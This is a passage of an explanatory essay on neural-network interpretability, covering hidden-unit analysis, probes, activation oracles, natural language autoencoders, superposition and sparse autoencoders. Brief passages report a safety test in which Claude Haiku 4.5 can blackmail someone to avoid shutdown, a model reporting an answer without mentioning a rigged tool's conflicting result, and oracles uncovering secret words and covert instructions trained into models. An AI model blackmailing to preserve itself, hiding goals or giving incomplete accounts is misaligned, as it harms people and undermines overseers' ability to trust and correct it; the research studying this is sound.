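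Work on interactions continued during the year that priorities shifted. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) included a note by Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner. According to its title, downstream connections predict which features will steer a model's behaviour. If this is right, you need to know what a feature connects to, as well as what it stands for, to tell whether changing it will make a difference. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

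### Those who would not give up

Many researchers commented on the DeepMind post, and not all of them objected. One had been sceptical of the reverse-engineering programme for years and called its disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another welcomed the new emphasis on concrete tests, arguing that a scientific approach earns its status by solving problems its practitioners recognise as important.

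The main objection in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* was that asking for results within ten years drives people away from important science. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, and that they would have done worse if they had considered only plans with a foreseeable benefit. Another researcher answered that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest, practical work.

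The examples of Newton and Darwin are somewhat selective, because people remember the curiosity-driven projects that succeeded and forget the others. DeepMind's team also allows curiosity-driven research, provided that researchers set a time limit (it aims for two weeks) and then look for an objective test of their findings. But two weeks is very short for a question as large as how a language model works. If the answer depends on an idea that takes years to develop, researchers who follow this rule are unlikely to find it.

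yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks the compromise itself is the mistake: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." One worry is that a tool for putting a model's thoughts into words may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. The worry is reasonable, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training method does not directly reward true explanations. But the choice is less stark than yogesh makes it. Finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model is a test with a score, and it is hard to do well on it without understanding something about the model.

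Cammarata replies, more hopefully, that researchers may have been tracing the wrong thing. In his view, the field began by studying networks' own units and circuits, and turned to stand-ins because the units looked hopelessly tangled. If the units are legible, researchers can follow the interactions in the original network, with no error nodes and no doubt about whether a stand-in works the same way. He also expects large numbers of AI agents to run the experiments, which would undercut an argument based on how long the work takes people. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, self-repair and long chains of reasoning would be as troublesome as before.

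## What methods for analysing hidden units show, and what they miss

Tracing the interactions in a large model is slow and leaves a lot out. Finding out only what the hidden units represent would be much easier, and Goldsmith pointed to techniques for doing so when he said that modellers know more about their networks than Green allowed. Those techniques are enough only if knowing what a network's hidden units represent also means knowing what the network does.

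### The same hidden units in different networks

A small network shows why these can come apart. It has two inputs and two hidden units. One hidden unit computes OR, so it is on when at least one input is on, and the other computes AND, so it is on only when both are. The output's threshold is 0.5. The table gives the output for two different pairs of weights from the OR unit and the AND unit:

| Inputs | OR unit | AND unit | Sum with weights 1 and −1 | Output | Sum with weights 0 and 1 | Output |
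|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network computes exclusive or with output weights of 1 and −1, AND with weights of 0 and 1, and OR with weights of 1 and 0. With weights of 0 and 0, its output is off for every input. The hidden units have the same activations in all four cases, so a method that examines only those activations must give the same result each time. A complete and correct description of these hidden units is therefore compatible with all four functions.

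Researchers who can see a network's outputs as well as its hidden units can tell which of the four functions it computes, but not always how the hidden units produce the outputs. For example, a third hidden unit could copy the first input. If its weight to the output is 0, and the other two weights are still 1 and −1, the network computes exclusive or and the copy has no effect on the output. If the weights are instead 2 for OR, −1 for AND and −1 for the copy, the sums for the four inputs, in the order of the table, are 0, 1, 2 and 0. The network still computes exclusive or, but now it depends on the copy. Without it, the last sum would be 1, and the output would be on when both inputs are on.

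These two networks have the same hidden activations and the same output for every input, but only one of them uses the copy. You have to look at the weights or interfere with the units to find out which one.

### Clusters in a network that reads aloud

Researchers began to analyse hidden units soon after backpropagation made them easy to train. In the late 1980s, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg studied NETtalk, their network for pronouncing English text. It received seven letters at a time and gave the sound of the middle one, using 80 hidden units. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat", they averaged each hidden unit's activation over every time that pairing occurred, which produced a list of 80 numbers per pairing.

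They then applied cluster analysis, which joins the two most similar lists, treats them as a single item and repeats this until everything belongs to one tree. Suppose there were only two hidden units, with average activations of 0.9 and 0.2 for "a", 0.8 and 0.3 for "e", 0.2 and 0.8 for "b", and 0.1 and 0.9 for "p". Cluster analysis would first join "a" to "e" and "b" to "p", and then join the two pairs, which are much further apart.

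In NETtalk's tree, the vowels formed one main branch and the consonants the other. Within the vowels, pairings with the same letter tended to be close together, while the consonants were grouped more by sound. This is good evidence that the hidden activations were organised in a way a linguist would recognise. That organisation is less surprising given that the output units coded how a speaker produces each sound, and vowels and consonants already differ in that code.

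Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained networks from three different sets of random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, but the trees were nearly the same. This supports Goldsmith, because the tree is a higher-level property that several networks share. It also means that nobody could work out from the tree alone what a given network's weights are or how it turns "c" into the right sound.

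### Components in a network that predicts words

In 1991, Jeffrey Elman analysed a network that read sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word. At each step, its 70 hidden units received the new word and their own previous activations, so they could carry information forward. Elman wanted to know how the network handled sentences like "boy who boys chase chases boy", in which the verb "chases" must agree with a noun several words earlier.

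He used principal component analysis, which treats each set of activations of the 70 units as a point in a 70-dimensional space. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. The second is the direction at right angles to the first in which they are most spread out, and so on. Plotting the activations for a sentence along one or two components gives a path that a person can look at.

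Along the second component, the paths for sentences with singular and plural subjects stayed apart while the network processed the clause between the subject and the main verb, then came back together after the verb. So the network retained the subject's number for as long as the task required it. Clustering couldn't have shown this, because averaging over every occurrence of a word removes the differences between contexts. Elman plotted the first component against the eleventh to show how the network represented clauses inside clauses.

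The eleventh component accounts for much less of the variation than the first, and someone who looked only at the top few would have missed what it showed.

### Small signals that matter

This danger arises even in very simple networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to make two independent yes-or-no judgements about the same list of on-off inputs. The easy judgement required only a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one depended on a highly nonlinear combination of them. The network made both judgements perfectly on inputs it had never seen, and its output units read both from the last hidden layer in the same way. Yet the easy judgement accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one for only about 5%.

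Suppose ten hidden units copy the answer to an easy judgement and an eleventh copies the answer to a hard one. If each answer is "yes" half the time, the easy judgement accounts for about 91% of the variance, and the first principal component reflects only that judgement. But an output unit can still get the hard answer perfectly through a single connection to the eleventh unit.

In a plot of the real network's top components, the points formed clear groups by the easy judgement, and the hard one had no visible influence. Looking at single units didn't help much, because most responded to the easy judgement, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one.

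A standard measure of similarity between networks also gave misleading results. A network trained on both judgements scored as very similar to one trained only on the easy judgement and very different from one trained only on the hard judgement. Even networks that had learned the same hard judgement didn't score as especially similar to one another. Neuroscientists use the same measure to compare artificial networks with brains, so they may overestimate how much the two have in common.

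Learning order is part of the reason. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and the gap narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard judgement beforehand. The other part is that a nonlinear function can have several quite different codes. Exclusive or is an example. Its hidden units can compute OR and AND, as above, or one can detect "first input only" and the other "second input only":

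| Inputs | OR, AND | First only, second only | Exclusive or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 0 | 1 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 0 | 0 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 1 1 | 0 0 | 0 |

The left-hand code is the same for the two middle rows, and the right-hand code is the same for the top and bottom rows. Each code loses a distinction that the other keeps, so neither can be computed from the other. A method that compares hidden activations could therefore show a difference between two networks that give identical answers.

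The experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) showed that biases in how much variance each feature explains also affect which features a network will use when it later learns a new task. But variance is a poor guide to what matters in the task the network is already doing.

Researchers also cannot solve the problem by treating all variation as equally important, because most of it is noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the network's output depends on only two dimensions of the last hidden layer, so the rest must be irrelevant to its behaviour. The output weights specify which two, so someone who looked at those weights could find the hard judgement at once instead of having to guess what to look for in the activations. This would be less simple in earlier layers, because a signal there passes through more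 nonlinear units before it reaches the output.

Lampinen and colleagues also give a more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers that stay encrypted throughout. A toy version works for addition. To have someone else add 3 and 4 in secret, you add 50 to the first and 70 to the second, and give them 53 and 74. They return 127, and you subtract 120 to get 7. The other person never sees the 3, the 4 or the 7. Full versions can carry out any calculation made up of additions and multiplications. They are too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason to expect trained networks to use more straightforward codes. Still, they prove that a system can compute systematically with a quantity that no simple inspection of its internal states would reveal.

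### Bands in a logic network

Green said in a 1998 article that nobody could describe the hidden units of LOGINET2, his logic network, in logical terms. István Berkeley, Michael Dawson and others had published such a description of a different logic network in 1995.

Their network judged whether arguments like those in an introductory logic course were valid. For each hidden unit, they plotted its activation for every argument as a dot along a line, shifting the dots up or down at random so that they didn't cover one another. For many units, the dots fell into bands separated by gaps. The researchers then looked for properties that all the arguments in a band shared.

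A unit's activations form bands when a few inputs affect it strongly and the rest hardly affect it. Suppose the word "or" in a certain place adds 0.6 to a unit's activation, and eight minor details each add 0.01. The activation is then between 0 and 0.08 for arguments without "or" in that place, and between 0.60 and 0.68 for arguments with it. The researcher can infer from the gap that something important separates the two groups.

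In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, Berkeley reports that the analysis showed the network had become sensitive to the main connective of each problem, which a successful network would need to take into account. The analysis also found "rules" that were often closely analogous to the natural deduction rules in logic textbooks. Berkeley suggests that the traditional rules may be the only way to determine validity. One network can't establish that, but this one does show that a logic network's hidden units can be described in logical terms. Green's failure to interpret LOGINET2 therefore doesn't show that such networks are opaque in general.

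Dawson concludes in LibreTexts' *Architectural Connectionism* that detailed interpretations of hidden units are "both possible and informative". He recommends looking for the simplest network that reliably learns the task, which bears on Green's complaint about optional units. If a network has more hidden units than it needs, some are likely to become detectors for odd, specialised properties, and the network may do badly on new examples. A simpler network is also easier to interpret, but only researchers who can choose the network's size can follow this advice.

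The bands were also probably easier to separate because the hidden units in this network responded most strongly to one particular sum and less to any higher or lower one. Berkeley acknowledges that finding out what hidden units are sensitive to was a "controversial and problematic issue" at the time. Bands, like clusters, show what a unit distinguishes, but to derive a rule of inference from them, the researchers had to consider how several units together led to the answer.

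### Removing parts of a microprocessor

In ablation, the researcher removes a unit and sees what changes. In the exclusive-or network, removing the AND unit leaves a network that computes OR, and removing the OR unit leaves one that is always off. In the network that computes AND from the same hidden units, removing the OR unit makes no difference. So ablation can distinguish the two networks, while methods that only examine hidden activations cannot.

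The results are much harder to interpret in a large system. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this and other methods from neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. They chose it because engineers understand it completely. They ran an accurate simulation of its 3,510 transistors, the switches that do its computing, and treated the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as its behaviours.

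They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. No transistor in the chip is specialised for *Donkey Kong*, although a neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might conclude that some cells were. Each of the 385 helps to carry out some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that one game needed and another didn't.

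Observing the transistors was just as misleading. The activity of some depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording show was directly related to brightness. They also used a method related to principal component analysis to reduce the activity of the whole chip to six components. One followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. Both findings were correct, but they gave little idea of how the chip processes information.

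Jonas and Kording tested these methods under unfavourable conditions. They simulated only the start of each game, so much of the chip's behaviour never appeared. They say that removing transistors would have taught them more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum. A chip is also not a neural network, and the successes with NETtalk and the logic network show that some of these methods can find real structure in trained networks. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can get results that look like discoveries in neuroscience from a system they have hardly begun to understand.

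The chip study also counts against the simple view that knowing every connection is enough to understand a system. Jonas and Kording had the chip's complete wiring diagram and knew exactly how each transistor responds to its inputs, which was enough to simulate the chip perfectly but not to explain it. When a program sorted transistors from part of the chip into types by their connections, the types partly matched real functions but didn't reveal how the processor works. Engineers know how transistors form logic gates, how gates form adders, and how adders and other parts carry out instructions. This is knowledge of interactions organised into levels, and a list of connections doesn't supply that organisation.

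### Probes and information that nobody uses

Clustering, component analysis and banding can turn up properties that nobody was looking for. With a probe, the researcher chooses the property first. To test whether the activations encode if a sentence's subject is singular or plural, for example, you run the network on many sentences, record the activations and train a simple classifier to tell the two apart using a weighted sum of the activations. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations contain the information. A probe can find a signal that accounts for very little of the variance, so it avoids part of the bias that Lampinen and colleagues describe, but only if a researcher thinks to test for that property.

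A probe can't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. In the exclusive-or network described earlier, an extra hidden unit copies the first input. A probe that reads only the OR and AND units can get the first input right at most three times in four, because those units don't distinguish "first only" from "second only". A probe that also reads the extra unit gets it right every time, and it does so even if that unit's weight to the output is 0, so its score is the same whether or not the unit affects the output.

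Language models can also have information in their activations that doesn't reach their output, even where you would expect to find it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) describes research by Yuan and colleagues on how confident language models say they are. A linear probe of a model's activations could predict whether the model's answer was correct, but the model's written confidence contained almost no information about this.

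Many researchers would say that the idle unit doesn't represent the first input, because a representation has to have an effect. Lampinen and colleagues, for example, count a pattern of activity as a representation only if people can reliably read the information from it and changing it alters the behaviour in the expected way. This definition is sensible, but it means you can't find out what a unit represents from its activations alone, because you also have to learn something about its effects.

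Intervention experiments can only test features that researchers have already found, usually by clustering, component analysis or probing. If those methods pick out the easy features, the experiments will confirm that these matter but leave the hard ones untested. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the effects of others, so researchers may wrongly conclude that they have found the only mechanism.

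### Asking a model about activations

Since at least 2024, researchers have been developing tools that describe activations in ordinary language. One is the activation oracle, a copy of a language model that learns to answer questions about the original model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave the oracle a question, such as whether a text is positive, along with placeholder symbols. They rescaled activations recorded from the original model and added them to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders. They trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some asked about the instructions the original model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the words just before or after the point where the researchers recorded the activations.

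The hardest tests involved information that didn't appear in the text. In one, other researchers had trained 20 copies of a model with 9 billion weights to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining the model's internals. In another test, a model secretly followed coded instructions, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method. The researchers also trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracles activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35% of the facts right. The oracles for three openly available models got about 14% right, although those models answered correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly.

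Oracles can recover some hidden information, but they miss most of it, and their wrong answers sound just like their right ones. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on secret words, and the oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples. Their stated confidence was not a useful signal. One oracle gave 100% confidence for both a correct answer and an incorrect one, and its average stated confidence was higher when it was wrong. Two other methods worked better. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often each answer came back gave a fairly trustworthy measure of confidence. Making the oracle choose from a list of 20 possible words also improved its accuracy, more than doubling it in one case, but someone investigating an unfamiliar model rarely has such a list.

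An oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it is absent from the activation. Accuracy depends heavily on which layer the activation comes from. One of the oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested was right 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% of the time with activations from halfway. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also distinguishes between a concept's presence in an activation and the oracle's ability to describe it correctly, and reports that further training can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts.

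### Descriptions that need not be true

To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, doesn't need such questions. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other rebuilds the activation from the text alone. Researchers train the two models together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. In the versions the researchers evaluated, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals.

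The method has produced some impressive leads. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began its reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue in the message. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, then searched the training data and found such examples.

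However, a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose the describing model always writes "horse" for a pig and "pig" for a horse. The rebuilding model can learn to swap them back, and the reconstruction will be perfect even though every description is false.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations even when its descriptions of them were false. An autoencoder of this kind normally begins by learning from another model's guesses about what the activations contain. In this test, on a model with 7 billion weights, the experimenters asked for false guesses instead. After full training, 99.3% of the claims in this autoencoder's descriptions were implausible, yet it captured 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for one that started from sensible guesses. The normal autoencoder's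 descriptions were also unreliable, with the share of plausible claims falling from 21% to 7.6% over the last stage of training.

One possible reason is that the descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when everything else was wrong, and that word may have been enough for most of the reconstruction. Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. When the experimenters added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting guess, it soon disappeared from the descriptions, because a sentence that never varies doesn't help with reconstruction.

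The experimenters used a small model and relatively little data, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 does much better. Even so, according to the same post, 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Anyone can check these claims against the text the model was reading. Claims about what the model was thinking are harder to check, and could be either more accurate or less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting themes more than details, and giving more weight to a claim that recurs across several neighbouring words.

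The researchers also use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculating tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. To check, the researchers made an attribution graph, which showed that the model had drawn on both answers, but more strongly on its own. The descriptions had revealed the earlier answer, but finding out how much it influenced the report required studying interactions within the model.

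Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that oracles give up mechanistic understanding for simplicity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge it, writing that their descriptions show what an activation encodes at one point, but not how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model implements.

### Two features for "green"

Two features with the same label can behave differently. In the main example from Anthropic's May 2026 note on downstream connections, researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, and two features that both seemed to mean "green" became active on the same word of the question. The features also responded to similar passages and promoted similar output words. But suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

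The researchers then looked at which later features each one was connected to, ranking the connections by their weights, adjusted for how often the features were active together. The feature that had no effect was connected mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the strings of letters and digits that specify colours on web pages. The other was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". So the researchers tested the feature that had no effect again, this time asking for the hexadecimal code for green. Suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

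To find out whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike, but only one of them changed the answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. They gave information about the features to Claude Opus 4.7, which ranked them from most to least likely to be the one that mattered. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would score 0.5 on average:

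| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it | 0.457 |
| Passages and favoured output words | 0.446 |
| Passages and later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual descriptions, the ranking was barely better than guessing. Its score of 0.457 corresponds to an average position of about 2.8 for the right feature in a group of five. Information about connections improved the score a little, to 0.355, which corresponds to an average position of about 2.4. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately chose features that were hard to tell apart, so the usual descriptions probably do better on ordinary features.

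Features that appear to represent the same concept can have different connections and different effects on behaviour. In one safety test, Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, but it generally refuses. Several of its features appeared to represent desperation. Most were connected to features for discussing desperation, and only one to features for acting on it. The model resorted to blackmail when the researchers strengthened that one, but not when they strengthened the others.

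Connections cannot replace labels. The connections of the "green" features were informative only because the researchers already knew what the later features represented. If they had known the feature for saying "green" only as number 30,412, a link to it would not have helped them predict what would happen. Some newer methods combine connections and labels from the start. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic improved in October 2026, identifies concepts in a model's intermediate layers by calculating how small changes in activations affect what comes later. It therefore labels an activation partly by its effects.

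### How far representations go by themselves

Representations alone can provide only one of the four kinds of understanding, which is knowing what a network's internal states stand for. They can provide this only if a state stands for whatever people can read from it. If a state must affect the network's behaviour to stand for something, researchers also need to run experiments or examine the weights.

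Representations often help with prediction. For example, a probe of a model's activations can predict that its answer is wrong. But someone must first have observed a link between the activations and the outcome. The exclusive-or network and the AND network have identical activations, so a link learned from one would mislead you about the other. Representations also help with control by suggesting which features to change. In the grass example, they suggested changing two features, but only one of those changes worked.

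A short explanation of why the output follows must include how the hidden units' representations combine, as well as what they are. In the exclusive-or network, the OR unit switches the output on unless the AND unit cancels its effect, and this cancelling is an interaction. The explanation doesn't need the AND unit's exact weight, because if the OR unit's weight is 1, any AND weight of −0.5 or lower would work.

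## Whether single units have single meanings

In the exclusive-or network, the OR unit and the AND unit each have one function that a person can name. Green thought that the hidden units of distributed networks generally have no such function, which is why his answer about unit 123 was "No reason in particular". Researchers later found many units in much larger networks that seemed to support his view. These units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

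Two studies from 2023 made the problem look severe. OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe units in the smaller model GPT-2, then checked how well each description predicted the unit's activations. Cammarata, who started the project, reports that it could interpret only about 1.7% of the units, even by its most generous measure. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) rated the units of a one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median unit scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

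### Three features in two units

The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by letting them share units. Suppose that a network has two units and needs to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If several features are present, each unit's activation is the sum of their numbers for that unit. A later unit reads a feature back by multiplying each of the two units' activations by the feature's number for that unit and adding the products. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. The −0.5 is the overlap between any two directions, and the later units can remove it by turning negative sums into 0.

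| Present | Activations | Sums for A, B, C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature perfectly and two at half strength, but three cancel out. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide only about 3 times in 10,000. A network that gave A and B a unit each and ignored C would make a mistake 100 times in 10,000. But if each feature is present half the time, two or more coincide half the time, and the average squared error is higher with shared units (0.56) than without them (0.50). Superposition therefore reduces error only when features are rare. Hinton and colleagues stated much the same condition for distributed codes in 1986.

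The first unit in this example responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic. However, a unit can be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses. In the earlier distributed code for a horse (1 1 0), a pig (0 1 1) and a dog (1 0 1), every unit helps to code two animals, but there are only as many animals as units. If activations add up when several animals are present, half of (first unit + second unit − third unit) gives exactly the amount of horse, whatever the amounts of pig and dog. Similar sums give the pig and the dog, so each animal can be recovered without interference from the others. Finding polysemantic units is therefore not enough to show that a network represents more features than it has units.

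### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who accepted the hypothesis needed a way to undo the sharing. Many of them turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations *x* as a much longer list of features *f*, nearly all of them at 0. Its encoder produces the list, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from it:

*f* = max(0, *E* × *x* + *b*)

rebuilt *x* = *D* × *f* + *c*

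*E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are lists of constants. Training adjusts all four to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = squared error of the rebuilt *x* + λ × sum of the activations in *f*

The number λ sets the size of the penalty for using features. In a common version, researchers also fix the length of each feature's direction in *D* at 1, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking *f* and enlarging *D*.

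If a sparse autoencoder with three features learned the three directions above, it would represent the activations (1, 0) with A alone, but it would set A's strength slightly too low. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when A is 0.95, because lowering A from 1 to 0.95 reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. The penalty makes the list of features readable, but it also makes the reconstruction slightly wrong.

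The penalty can also favour the wrong features. When A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and using A and B at full strength to reconstruct them incurs a penalty of 2λ. A fourth feature pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would reconstruct the same activations with a penalty of λ. If the autoencoder had room for more features, the penalty would therefore favour learning "A and B together" as a single feature, even though the network has only the separate features A and B.

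The features an autoencoder finds depend on how many it is set up to learn. Bricken and colleagues found that one feature for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, split into three in a larger autoencoder. In 2025 Leask and colleagues reported, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, that an apparently simple feature for Einstein could be broken into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The features also depend on the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features, which is evidence against the idea that they recover a single list belonging to the network.

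Autoencoders also leave out much of the original activation. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including kinds that did not appear in training. In March 2025 the team reported that an ordinary probe of the activations was nearly perfect, while classifiers that used the autoencoders' features did worse. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team stopped prioritising research on sparse autoencoders. This kind of test favours probes, though, because researchers mainly want autoencoders for finding things that nobody thought to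 look for.

These failings are compatible with superposition, since a network might combine its features in a way that sparse autoencoders are bad at separating. But the failings did make researchers more willing to look at single units again.

### What the cat-and-car unit responds to

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped persuade the field that a single unit can have several meanings. In an October 2026 essay, he argues that he and others misread their best examples, which came from InceptionV1, an image recogniser from 2014.

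The most famous example is a unit that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had studied such units partly by feature visualisation, in which a program starts with a meaningless image and repeatedly changes it to raise the unit's activation. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains that the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that the program tended to add whiskers and fur, whatever the unit detected. Cammarata's team made the generated images activate the network more as real photographs do, and also looked at what lowered the unit's activation. They concluded that the unit detects a sharp V shape. Foxes' faces, flames and the jets from a fireboat activate it, and round things suppress it.

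This reading is better than the old one because it covers cases the old one doesn't, such as the response to flames. Nothing about cats or cars would lead anyone to expect that response.

The second example seemed to show superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that spread into a group of dog units, and they thought the network was storing the car there for later units to recover. On re-examination, no later unit recovered the car from those units. According to 高, the supposed dog units respond to things that face the camera and are symmetrical, and a car seen from the front fits that description. Cammarata says he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other in print.

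That removes the best-known evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, but other evidence remains that some of its features do not correspond to single units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. Researchers already knew of units that detect curves at various angles, with gaps between some of the angles. The autoencoders revealed detectors that filled gaps and could not be found by examining units one at a time. They also split some polysemantic units into parts with clearer meanings. Some of the network's features therefore seem to be spread across several units. This could be superposition, or it could be a code like the one for the three animals, which only needs translating.

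### A last layer that people can read

Researchers originally could interpret almost no units in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata thinks the model's design made its later layers overflow, and that weak tools made the units look harder to interpret than they were. He reports that after later improvements to the design, with the same amount of training data and the same model size, 99–100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, whose residual connections let a layer add to what it receives instead of replacing it.

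People judged these units largely by looking at the photographs that activate each one most, together with improved visualisations. The V-shape story is a reason to be cautious about this method, since experienced researchers had also looked at pictures for the cat-and-car unit. A percentage that depends on whether a person finds the pictures coherent is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about new pictures.

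Cammarata also trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had units for broader categories. A small network might have one unit for cars, where a large one has units for many kinds of car. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated things in single units when they have too few units, because the small versions should then have done so most. In an extreme case, DeepTech深科技 reports, he cut one layer from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network. Units for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops, replaced units that had detected curves at particular angles.

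This is good evidence against the crudest version of superposition, on which any shortage of units produces arbitrary mixtures, but weaker evidence against the version in the calculation above. That calculation shows that sharing units works badly for features that are often present together, and curves appear in almost every photograph. Superposition is most plausible for rare features, and a language model has to represent a great many of those.

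### Ninety per cent of what?

The language models therefore matter more. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a unit's activation, so a unit that takes both positive and negative values has two. If 90% of poles have one main job and a unit's two poles are independent, only 81% of units have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs may differ.

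The share of units that seem to have a single meaning depends heavily on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. One unit in Cammarata's essay responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Counting only strong activations gives it one meaning, while counting all of them could give it several. Some of the apparent extra meanings were errors caused by the tool, which used only the preceding text as context and so didn't show that the unit was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. In the small sets he examined more closely, counting strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of units are not arbitrary mixtures. He puts little weight on a single score and restored the number only because early readers felt lost without one.

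Deciding what counts as one job is harder. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a unit starts by responding to one thing and during training adds related things, each of which can lead to more. One unit began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 illustrates the idea with a unit that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and reaches broccoli by way of other yellow things, round things and dogs in fields of flowers. With enough steps, a person could connect almost anything to anything, but researchers can test the claim by saving copies of a network during training and checking whether the unit acquired its responses in the proposed order. Cammarata reports that the idea has held up wherever he has watched units develop.

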